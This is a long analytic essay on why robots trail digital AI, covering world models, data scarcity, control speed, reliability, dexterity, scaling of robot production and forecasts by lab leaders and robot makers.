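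A robot could use such a world model to plan. In their published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how, in science, a computer can use a model that predicts the results of interventions to search for one that produces the desired result. LeCun's example is designing a chemical compound, but he says the same idea applies to treating patients and controlling robots. To put a glass on a shelf, a robot would start with its current view and a candidate series of movements. The model would predict where the glass would end up, and the robot would adjust the movements until the prediction matched the goal. The robot wouldn't need a recording of anyone putting that glass on that shelf.

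In a discussion at Davos, LeCun said that the kung fu and backflips in humanoid robot demonstrations were computed in advance, and that none of the companies behind them had "any idea how to make those robots smart enough to be useful". He has also called language models "largely hopeless for robotics".

On LeCun's view, robots wouldn't trail human-level AI by much, because both need good world models. But the robotics lag is counted from when AI can do computer work, and language models might match people at that work without being intelligent in LeCun's sense. In that case his argument implies a longer lag, because existing methods would automate office work while robots would still need one that nobody has perfected.

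LeCun's criticism of language models is now harder to defend when applied to computer work, because an AI system that solves the Navier–Stokes problem is doing more than fooling people with fluent language. But his claim about robots could still be right, since Moravec's paradox suggests that a system can be excellent at mathematics and still poor at physical tasks.

LeCun also has a commercial reason to criticize language models. AMI Labs, which develops world models as an alternative, raised more than $1 billion in its first funding round. Huang's company, Nvidia, was among the investors, so it stands to gain whichever approach succeeds. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun describes Silicon Valley as stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging" and presents world models as Europe's opportunity.

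### The reply from robot builders

Sergey Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops robot foundation models such as π0. Patel's September 2025 interview with him is titled "Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think".

The best reply to LeCun is that vision-language-action models also train on recordings of robots, so they don't have to learn about the physical world from text alone. A robot would need an enormous amount of practice to learn by itself what a cup is and that dirty ones belong in the sink. Starting from a language model provides that knowledge, so the scarce robot data can be used to teach movement.

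The robots could also gather more of that data themselves. According to a Japanese summary of the interview, Levine expected a self-reinforcing cycle to begin within ten years, or by September 2035. In that cycle, robots useful enough to put to work gather experience that improves the model, and the better model can take on more work. "Within ten years" is an outer limit, so his best guess may be much earlier. If he is right, robots can learn how the world behaves by working in it, without first needing the kind of world model LeCun wants.

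The evidence from 2026 favors Levine's view that language models help. They lead Playground's rankings, which is hard to reconcile with "largely hopeless". DeepMind's Gemini-based model also needs few examples to adapt to a new robot body, which suggests that much of what it has learned carries over.

LeCun's claims about what the robots still can't do are better supported. Even the best system in Playground's tests is unreliable at most tasks. Kadam and Parsa also present evidence that some models fail after small changes to a scene, as one would expect if the models had learned to copy movements without understanding their effects.

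The two approaches can be combined. Some developers already build robot models on video generators, and DeepMind works on world models alongside Gemini. So LeCun could be right that robots need to predict the effects of their actions but wrong that the industry's path is a dead end.

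## Why would robots lag, and would smarter AI close the gap?

Robots trail digital AI partly because they have little data to learn from and must react faster than large AI models can respond. They also need to be very reliable, their hands are poor, and they take time to build. A far more capable AI could probably solve most of the data and control problems. It would help less with reliability and hardware, because companies would still have to make the hands, test them until they wear out, and equip the factories.

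### Too little data

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains the paradox as a shortage of data. AI can learn many skills that programmers can't spell out, but only if it has examples. People write a lot about mathematics and code, but nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how to do it and can't quite explain it.

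Robot models have much less training data than language models. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, so a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed the equivalent of 500 million hours of reading. Xiaomi's robot model learned from a little over 100,000 hours of recordings, about 5,000 times less. The comparison is rough, since an hour of video holds more raw information than an hour of text, though much of that information is repetitive.

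Robots could close this gap by recording data as they work. If each robot recorded 5,000 hours a year, 10,000 robots would take ten years to reach 500 million hours, and 100,000 would take one year. Levine expects this cycle, but it can't start without useful robots.

A smarter AI might need less data, as people do. Physical Intelligence tested this on household challenges set by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Its model had already practiced many other tasks, and it needed less than nine hours of additional recordings for most of the new ones. A standard vision-language model with no robot training failed at every task when given the same recordings. Broad physical experience made new skills much easier to learn, and general knowledge from the web did not replace it, at least in a 2025 model.

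Robots need more data to make a skill work in new surroundings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make these robots fail, and that each step toward generality seems to take ten times as much data. Better simulators could supply some of that data. Writing them is mostly programming and physics, which AI is already good at. But simulators will be least reliable for soft or slippery things, whose movements are hard to predict.

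### Fast reactions

A legged robot has to correct its balance constantly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a language model would have to issue about 83 commands a second to control one directly. The models tested issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, at least 200 times too slow. A larger model in a data center may be more capable, but it adds delay. Daniela Rus, director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, says in McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics* that if a robot waits even a few seconds for the cloud, the answer may no longer fit the situation. She wants models that can run on the robot.

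The models had weaknesses besides being slow. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model chose its next command, but no model got a collapsed humanoid to its feet. With a robot arm, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks.

The models did much better when a small, fast network produced the movements and they only supervised it. On familiar tasks, though, every model made the network perform worse than it did alone by overriding good movements. On three new tasks that the network could never complete alone, the strongest models had some successes.

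With this arrangement, the clever model doesn't have to become 200 times faster, because it can leave the movements to a fast controller. It may also be able to write or train that controller. Several models in the study wrote programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds. That result is modest, but AI has improved fastest at programming, so smarter AI would probably remove the control obstacle first.

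### Project Fetch

Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog show how uneven the progress has been. In August 2025 the company randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them experienced with robots, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to make its robot fetch a beach ball. They first used the manufacturer's controller, then steered the robot with a program they had written, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

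The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On four programming tasks that both teams finished, the Claude team took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were many ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude wrongly ruled out the easiest method, and Ilie and colleagues report that the organizers eventually gave that team a hint.

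Claude wasn't an advantage on every task. The team without it wrote its steering program faster, although the Claude team's program was easier to use because it showed live video. The Claude team also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. The Claude team trained its robot to recognize a green ball, but the robot had trouble seeing the ball on green artificial grass. By the end of the day, the robot could find the ball and push it around, but not bring it back.

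Two teams working for one day are a very small sample. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people. But the hint probably made Claude's advantage look smaller.

Anthropic published a follow-up in June 2026, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming without a team. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and its move to each new task. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 finished the four tasks in less than ten minutes on average, about 19 times faster than the team with Claude and 38 times faster than the team without. Before the first experiment, Anthropic had tested Opus 4.1 alone on the tasks, and it got stuck connecting to the robot. The company made no special effort to improve its models' robotics skills in the meantime.

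Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball, because it moved the robot into position behind the ball but failed to make the small corrections needed as the ball rolled. People using the handheld controller could do this after some practice, and a more experienced researcher wrote a program that did it, so the robot's body was good enough. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely write such a program with more time and supporting software. The robot came with walking software, so Claude never had to control its legs.

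In less than a year, the time needed for the computer work in this project fell from hours to minutes, while the part that depended on physical skill remained unsolved. Robotics engineers do a lot of this kind of computer work, so AI could speed up robotics research well before it can control a robot skillfully. This is one of the better reasons to expect a short lag.

### Rare failures

Robots need to be very reliable because they can't always undo a mistake and because small error rates add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. To reach 95%, it has to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of their attempts at Holson's tasks, on average.

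The last few percent can take years. Holson points out that Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, had cars on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. Smarter AI should shorten this stage, because a robot that notices it has dropped a sock can pick it up. Berman and colleagues found that newer models are better at recognizing when a planned movement will fail. But a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping a patient.

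For those, a manufacturer has to show that failures are extremely rare. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a robot will seriously injure someone less than once in a million hours. By a standard statistical rule, the robots must run for about three million hours without such an injury. A thousand robots working around the clock would need about four months, and a major change to the design could mean starting again. A better AI might pass the first time, but the test would take just as long unless regulators accepted simulated tests or the manufacturer had more robots.

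### Can robots manage without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have made Roomba vacuum cleaners and factory robots, thinks today's methods won't produce human-like dexterity at all. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that AI learned to recognize speech and images from huge datasets, but only after engineers had put the raw signals into a form that kept what mattered. For speech, they could draw on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch.

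People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a laboratory video in which a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles and takes four times as long. Videos of people's hands, which Tesla and the robot maker Figure had chosen as training data, record the movements but not what the hands feel.

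Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Robots usually learn to map sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He is a little more hopeful about hands alone, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he keeps his old forecast that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040.

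The best reply comes from Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust AI. Brooks had cited Holson's challenges as examples of what robots couldn't do. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 challenges without force sensors. Cameras on their wrists let them judge force by sight, for instance from how far a knife bends and squashes the bread. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on cameras. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

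Holson's results show that sight can replace more of touch than Brooks allowed. The match video also supports this, since the woman did eventually light the match. Brooks's argument is stronger for work the hand does out of sight, such as finding the right object in a bag pocket. Mechanics and nurses often work by feel, and Holson admits that nobody knows yet how robots will do this.

Some of the remaining failures were purely mechanical. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. No AI could have done those two tasks with that gripper. A smarter AI could do more with clumsy hands, as people do when they wear mittens, and could help design better hands. But Rus told McKinsey that robots still need finer artificial skin, faster cameras and smaller, more precise motors, all of which someone has to manufacture and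 test.

Brooks also warns that full-sized walking robots are dangerous to stand near. They stay upright by putting a lot of energy into their legs, and when one falls, its legs can hit a bystander hard. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much and needs at least eight times the energy. An emergency stop button doesn't prevent falls, because a balancing robot falls when its power is cut. Better AI could make falls rarer, but wheels are a simpler solution. Holson prefers them, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have them.

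### Cotra and Lee on brains and bodies

Altman's emphasis has moved from the robot's body to its brain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about the same question. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, they discuss when AI could keep itself going if every human died. It would have to run mines, power plants and chip factories, and build and repair its own robots, a much harder milestone than a robot that can do housework. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

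Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their AI isn't good enough. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful, and manufacturers would have a strong reason to build more. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

Lee has more doubts about robots' bodies. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut, with an imagined prototype robot that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days. When he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus, the robots worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere. Six years later, the company is far bigger but its robots still aren't everywhere, which he attributes to maintenance, reliability and thin profits.

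He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs with specialized machines and hire people for the rest. A fixed robot arm is cheaper than a humanoid if someone can carry the parts to it. The remaining tasks would be scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles, so he thinks AI would still need tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on those workers' knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

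The best reply to Lee is that the delivery robots he cites ran on much weaker AI and earned little money, while a robot that could do most manual work would attract far more investment. The best reply to Cotra is that Starship's robots spread slowly even though they worked, and better software won't stop a motor from wearing out. Cotra said she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated, which hasn't happened in 2026. Lee said he would expect a shorter one if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands.

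Lee accepts that AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them cheaply. AI could therefore change physical work a great deal during the lag, while people still do the manual labor.

### Building enough robots

Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd put humanoid production at perhaps 10,000 a year in early 2025. Output has probably grown since then, because the Chinese company Unitree alone shipped more than 5,000 humanoids that year. The table therefore also shows an assumed starting rate of 40,000 a year. Year 1 is when manufacturers produce the starting number.

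| Growth in yearly output | 1 million built, starting at 10,000 | 100 million built, starting at 10,000 | 1 million built, starting at 40,000 | 100 million built, starting at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% a year | Year 12 | Year 26 | Year 8 | Year 22 |
| Doubling | Year 7 | Year 14 | Year 5 | Year 12 |
| Fourfold | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 4 | Year 7 |

The growth rate matters much more than the starting figure. If output doubles every year, starting with four times as many robots saves only two years. The 38% comes from Brooks's January scorecard. It is the yearly growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket over eight years, which Brooks calls very high for a complex technology. Robots are easier to mass-produce than rockets. Production can also grow much faster from a small base, at least for a while, as Talla's figures for mobile robots show.

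These totals count every robot built, including those that have worn out. If each robot lasted only a year, about half of the total would still be working in the doubling case, and each date would come about a year later.

Robots would cost less as production grew. Todd starts from about $100,000 a robot and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, so ten doublings would bring it down to about $11,000. That would take ten years if output doubled every year and five if it quadrupled.

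AI could speed up robot production by designing robots with fewer parts, planning factories and guiding inexperienced workers. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that hardware takes longer. His examples come from a time when people did all the engineering, so they may overstate the delay. But even with perfect plans, companies would need to make the machine tools, motors and gears before the robots.

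Amodei's "year or two" could therefore be enough time for powerful AI to master most of the tasks that existing robot bodies can perform, and for tens of thousands of new robots to start work. If manufacturers built 10,000 robots in the first year, they would build a total of 30,000 over two years if output doubled in the second year, or 50,000 if it quadrupled.

Robots couldn't take over most physical work within two years of powerful AI arriving. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that billions of people do such work. To build even 100 million robots in two years, manufacturers that made 10,000 in the first year would have to make 10,000 times as many in the second. They could build more if large factories were already running when powerful AI arrived. But even at full speed, Tesla's Fremont line could make only two million robots in two years,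 at most one for every thousand people who do physical work.

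## How much would the physical world slow progress made by AI?

AI may have to wait for other parts of the physical world besides robots. Cells take time to grow, patients to recover and factories to build, however clever the person or machine in charge. Amodei thinks biology could still advance about ten times as fast as it does now. Forethought, a research group, argues that robots could one day double their numbers in weeks or even days, though only after a slower start. Narayanan, who rejects Moravec's paradox, and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves quickly.

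### When more intelligence stops helping

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei assumes that powerful AI already exists and asks what it could achieve in the next five to ten years. He rejects the view that AI would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that AI would add very little because progress depends on data and on how fast society can change. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much sooner.

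Amodei then borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Similarly, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. He calls the benefit of a little more intelligence its marginal return, and lists five factors that could keep it low. He doesn't apply the list to robots, but each factor has a counterpart in robotics.

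| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | A counterpart in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | Engineers must run a hand for months to learn whether it lasts for months |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more particle accelerator data | Few recordings exist of what hands feel |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Soft and slippery objects move unpredictably |
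| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change habits | Regulators and families may not accept a robot near children |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors | A motor can deliver only so much power for its weight |

Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back most at first. Over time, AI could find ways around all of them except the laws of physics, for instance by developing a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments, or by helping to build a bigger accelerator. He also thinks AI will probably build smarter AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because a smarter AI still has to wait for experiments to finish.

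### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei makes his most detailed forecast about biology, his former field. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often.

His evidence is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could work on many at once.

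Amodei concludes that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Researchers can run many experiments at once, but they often need the results of one round to design the next. More intelligence can reduce the number of rounds but not eliminate them.

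Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, since it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked very well, in nine months. He thinks a good drug could get through the whole process in about a year. But some results would take much longer to confirm. He thinks AI might double the human lifespan, but says that even if it did so within ten years, people might not know by then.

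Amodei's forecast relies heavily on famous breakthroughs, which often look obvious in hindsight. For every overlooked idea like CRISPR, there may have been many that seemed just as promising but failed in the laboratory. If only an experiment can tell the two apart, having more ideas mainly lengthens the queue for experiments. But nobody has ever put the equivalent of millions of brilliant researchers to work on shortening that queue, so he could also be too cautious.

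Amodei is less confident about economic growth, which depends more on people and institutions. His 2024 essay describes growth of 20% a year in the developing world as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. In January 2026, he cited the essay as suggesting that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible, without limiting the claim to developing countries or calling it a dream. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years, and at 20%, in less than four. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, but they were catching up with richer countries, which a country that is already rich can't do.

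Amodei's 2024 essay mentions robotics as one use of powerful AI but gives no date for it, saying only that people will probably keep an advantage over AI in the physical world "for a significant time". Fifteen months later, he worried that physical work wouldn't protect workers for long. He may have become more optimistic about robots, or he may have meant only a few years by "a significant time". He also wrote that the advantage might be only relative, meaning that people could keep doing physical jobs even after robots became better at them, as long as robots were scarce or had more valuable work to do.

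### How a slow step limits the whole project

Suppose a project takes ten years, with seven years of thinking, design and analysis and three years of physical work that AI can't speed up. If AI does the thinking, design and analysis *s* times as fast, the project takes 3 + 7/*s* years.

| Speed of the thinking | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | None |
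| 10 times as fast | 3.7 years | 2.7 times |
| 100 times as fast | 3.07 years | 3.26 times |
| Instant | 3 years | 3.33 times |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work can't go any faster, the whole project can go at most 1/*p* times as fast. In this example, making the thinking ten times faster achieves most of the possible gain, and making it another ten times faster saves only about seven and a half months. For the project to go ten times as fast, physical work could take up no more than 10% of the original time.

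Amodei's tenfold forecast for biology can still be right, because AI might reduce the amount of physical work. If better planning made half of the experiments unnecessary, the limit on the speedup would rise from 3.3 times to 6.7 times.

The field could also run more projects at once. Suppose ten teams together finish one project a year, and each team's laboratory stands idle while the team thinks. If the thinking were instant, the same ten laboratories could finish 3.3 projects a year. Finishing ten a year would require 30 laboratories, which someone would have to build and staff. If robots couldn't yet do most laboratory work, the supply of trained people would limit how many experiments AI could run, so a long robotics lag would slow science too.

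The same arithmetic applies to developing robots. If engineers needed three months to build and test each version of a hand, they could complete four to eight versions in the "year or two" that Amodei mentioned to Patel. That might be enough to produce a very dexterous hand, since they could try many variants in each round, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the hand lasted for five years. Hassabis had this sort of delay in mind when he spoke of "hardware in the loop".

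### Robots that build robots

The physical world would slow progress less if the supply of physical labor could grow as quickly as the supply of intelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then run the entire supply chain, from mines and refineries to trucks and factories, and build more robots, which would build chip factories and data centers. He writes that the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different".

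The passage begins with "if", and Altman gives no date for any of it. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) quotes it as an example of statements that often read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel. But there is nothing impossible about machines that make machines. The difficulty lies in how much would have to be true before the loop could start:

- **The robots can do nearly every job in the chain.** If people still had to do 10% of the work, the existing workforce could support at most ten times today's output.
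- **They last long enough.** Suppose each robot's labor produces one new robot a year. If robots never wore out, their number would double every year. If they lasted two years, it would grow by about 62% a year, and if they lasted one year, they would only replace themselves.
- **The rest of the chain grows with them.** More robots need more motors, metal, chips and electricity, and the scarcest of these would set the pace.
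- **They cost less than people at this work.** Anthropic found that robots can rarely compete with workers on price today.
- **Owners and governments want it to happen.** A robot that is building other robots isn't cleaning a house, and a new mine needs a permit.

Even the first million robots would take five to seven years to build if production doubled every year from its recent level. They would also be a small workforce for so much industry, doing the work of six million people if each matched six people by working day and night at the pace of the best workers.

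The first condition is the hardest to meet. Robots that could run mines, drive trucks and repair factory machines would already match people at much physical work, so the robotics lag would be nearly over before Altman's loop began. The loop could greatly shorten the time from the first capable robots to billions of them, but it couldn't produce those first robots.

### How fast could robots multiply?

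Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which calls itself a rough research note, describes how such a loop might develop. It argues that physical growth would start after AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, partly because robots have less data to learn from and because AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy.

Physical growth would also be slower at first. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year and that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. It guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. Software is also much easier to copy than robots. Even a company that had perfected a humanoid would need years to make a million of them.

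In the first of Forethought's three stages, AI directs human workers, as Lee also expects, and coordinates whole factories. Forethought estimates that this could roughly double workers' productivity and triple that of firms, and that the number of manual workers might double as office workers lose their jobs. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate seems optimistic, because the tripling comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and top firms may also have newer machines and better products, which advice alone can't supply.

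In the second stage, robots do all the work of making more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates, using two methods, that fully automated factories would at first double the stock in about a year.

One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about half of their physical capital. If they had made only factories and machines, they could have doubled their capital in about two years. Forethought thinks AI could make them two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less.

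The other method calculates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that did as much as six of them would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. But manufacturers would also have to build new factories, which usually takes one to two years and costs far more if they rush. After allowing for this and for savings on human labor, Forethought again estimates about a year.

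Production would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. The table uses the middle figure, three, and starts from Altman's million robots.

| Years since the loop began | Time to double | Number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 1 million |
| 3 | 6 months | 8 million |
| 4.5 | 3 months | 64 million |
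| 5.25 | 6 weeks | 512 million |
| 5.6 | 3 weeks | 4.1 billion |

On these assumptions, almost all of the growth comes in the last year. The loop would make little difference in its first two years, when a million robots would become four million. The result depends heavily on the starting speed. If the first doubling took two years, every date in the table would be twice as far away. Forethought isn't consistent about how long the first doubling would take, and says at one point in its appendix that early doublings would probably take "a few years".

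Both of Forethought's estimates leave out part of the economy. Factories can't double in number if mines, power stations and ports don't keep up, and people would want some of the output for themselves. Forethought concedes that if one kind of equipment proves much harder to improve than robots, it could hold back everything else. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years, as Forethought points out, but their makers could draw on materials, power and workers from a much larger economy. Robot makers would lose that advantage once robots made up most of the economy.

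The third stage, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom, is much more speculative. Forethought bases its limit of days or weeks on how fast living things multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. It also extends today's learning curves from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion, roughly the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. The middle version of that calculation gives a doubling time of a few hours and the most aggressive gives less than a second, so trends for ordinary manufactured goods are a poor guide when extended that far.

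### Would people be the slowest part?

Forethought mostly asks how fast robots could multiply if people allowed it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people and institutions will slow AI's effects far more. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world, and expect its effects on the economy to unfold "on the timescale of decades".

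Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes an account of how inventions come into full use, which has four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and finally organizations and laws change to make full use of them. The earlier steps depend on lessons from the later ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human because it could practice against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers had to put each version on real roads, collect data and improve it before they could try harder conditions.

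General-purpose robots will probably develop more like self-driving cars than like AlphaZero, because many of their mistakes will appear only in real homes and workplaces. Even software that does well in tests can do badly in use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

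History offers some support for a long delay. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam began to raise productivity substantially only after 1830. The industries that used it were at first too small to affect the whole economy, and employers had to move workers into factories. Employers later had to redesign production lines to use electricity.

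In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly, so rapid progress alone doesn't refute this view. They don't think AI that improves itself would change this, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

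In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs. Thompson had pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. This is reasonable evidence about the AI of the time, but it predates the much faster progress that Amodei described in September. We also can't infer from it how companies would respond to an AI that could do the whole job.

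Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superhuman intelligence would help as much as Amodei expects. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because the outcomes depend so much on chance. Even if they are right, AI that thought only as well as people could still matter because of its speed and scale, as Second Thoughts points out. For example, many copies of an AI could monitor AI research experiments and stop the unpromising ones early, which would free computing power for better ones.

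The comparison with steam and electricity may also not hold for AI. Factory owners had to rearrange their work to suit those technologies, whereas Second Thoughts suggests that a capable enough AI could adapt itself to the work. Humanoid robots apply the same idea to physical jobs, since they should fit into buildings and use tools designed for people. Companies that adopt AI quickly could also drive slower ones out of business. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei similarly expects startups either to help large companies adopt AI or to replace them. A robotics startup would find this harder than a software company, because it would need factories as well as customers.

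Some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect is also a choice. They write that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow developers to experiment rapidly on people and organizations. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. A government that cared more about speed than safety could allow such experiments, and other countries might then feel pressure to follow.

Robots would meet much less of this resistance in mines and factories, where a company can use them on its own property without persuading the public to accept them, and can redesign the site to suit them. They could therefore spread through heavy industry, including the factories that make more robots, years before families or hospitals trusted them to lift a patient.

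## How do robot makers' promises differ from the lab leaders' forecasts?

Robot makers promise to deliver a particular machine by a stated date, often at a stated price. The lab leaders mostly forecast what robots in general will be able to do. The makers' promises are easier to check, and some makers have already missed their dates. But a maker can keep its promise with a robot that does only one job or that a person controls remotely, so we may learn little from its success about how long robots will trail digital AI.

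Altman's forecast that robots will be on the streets some years after 2027 sets no deadline. An agreement of November 12, 2026, between Apptronik, the Texas maker of the Apollo humanoid, and the warehouse operator GXO is more specific. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that GXO may take up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, and that the first should start work in North America in late 2027. Anyone will be able to check by early 2028 whether they did. However, the agreement is only a letter of intent, which normally commits a customer to much less than an order does.

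### Six robot makers

The table covers six humanoid makers other than Tesla. Brett Adcock runs Figure and Peggy Johnson runs Agility, both American companies. Bernt Børnich runs 1X, which began in Norway and builds its robots in California. Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in China, and the carmaker Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics.

| Maker | Announced | Promise or forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
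| Figure | January 2024 | Robots at work in BMW's South Carolina factory | Figure reported more than 1,250 hours of work there by November 2025 |
| Figure | February 2025 | First tests in homes in 2025 | Adcock later planned them for 2026 |
| Figure | 2026 | Home pilots with thousands of robots by 2028 | Not yet due |
| Figure | May 2026 | Home robots for about $600 a month in the "near term" | No date |
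| 1X | October 2025 | NEO robots in American homes in 2026, for $20,000 each | In production, with first deliveries due by the end of the year |
| Agility | March 2025 | Digit robots work alongside people in 2025 | Agility is designing its next model for this, with general sale planned for the end of 2027 |
| Agility | September 2026 | About 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030 | About ten built |
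| Boston Dynamics and Hyundai | January 2026 | Atlas robots sort parts in Hyundai's Georgia factory from 2028 and assemble components by 2030 | Not yet due |
| Apptronik | November 2026 | First robots at GXO in late 2027 | Letter of intent |
| Unitree | August 2025 | Robotics has its ChatGPT moment within five years | Wang now says two to ten years |

Figure kept its promise to BMW, though on a small scale. Figure reported that over 11 months its robots worked 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. A person working full time would work that many hours in about seven months.

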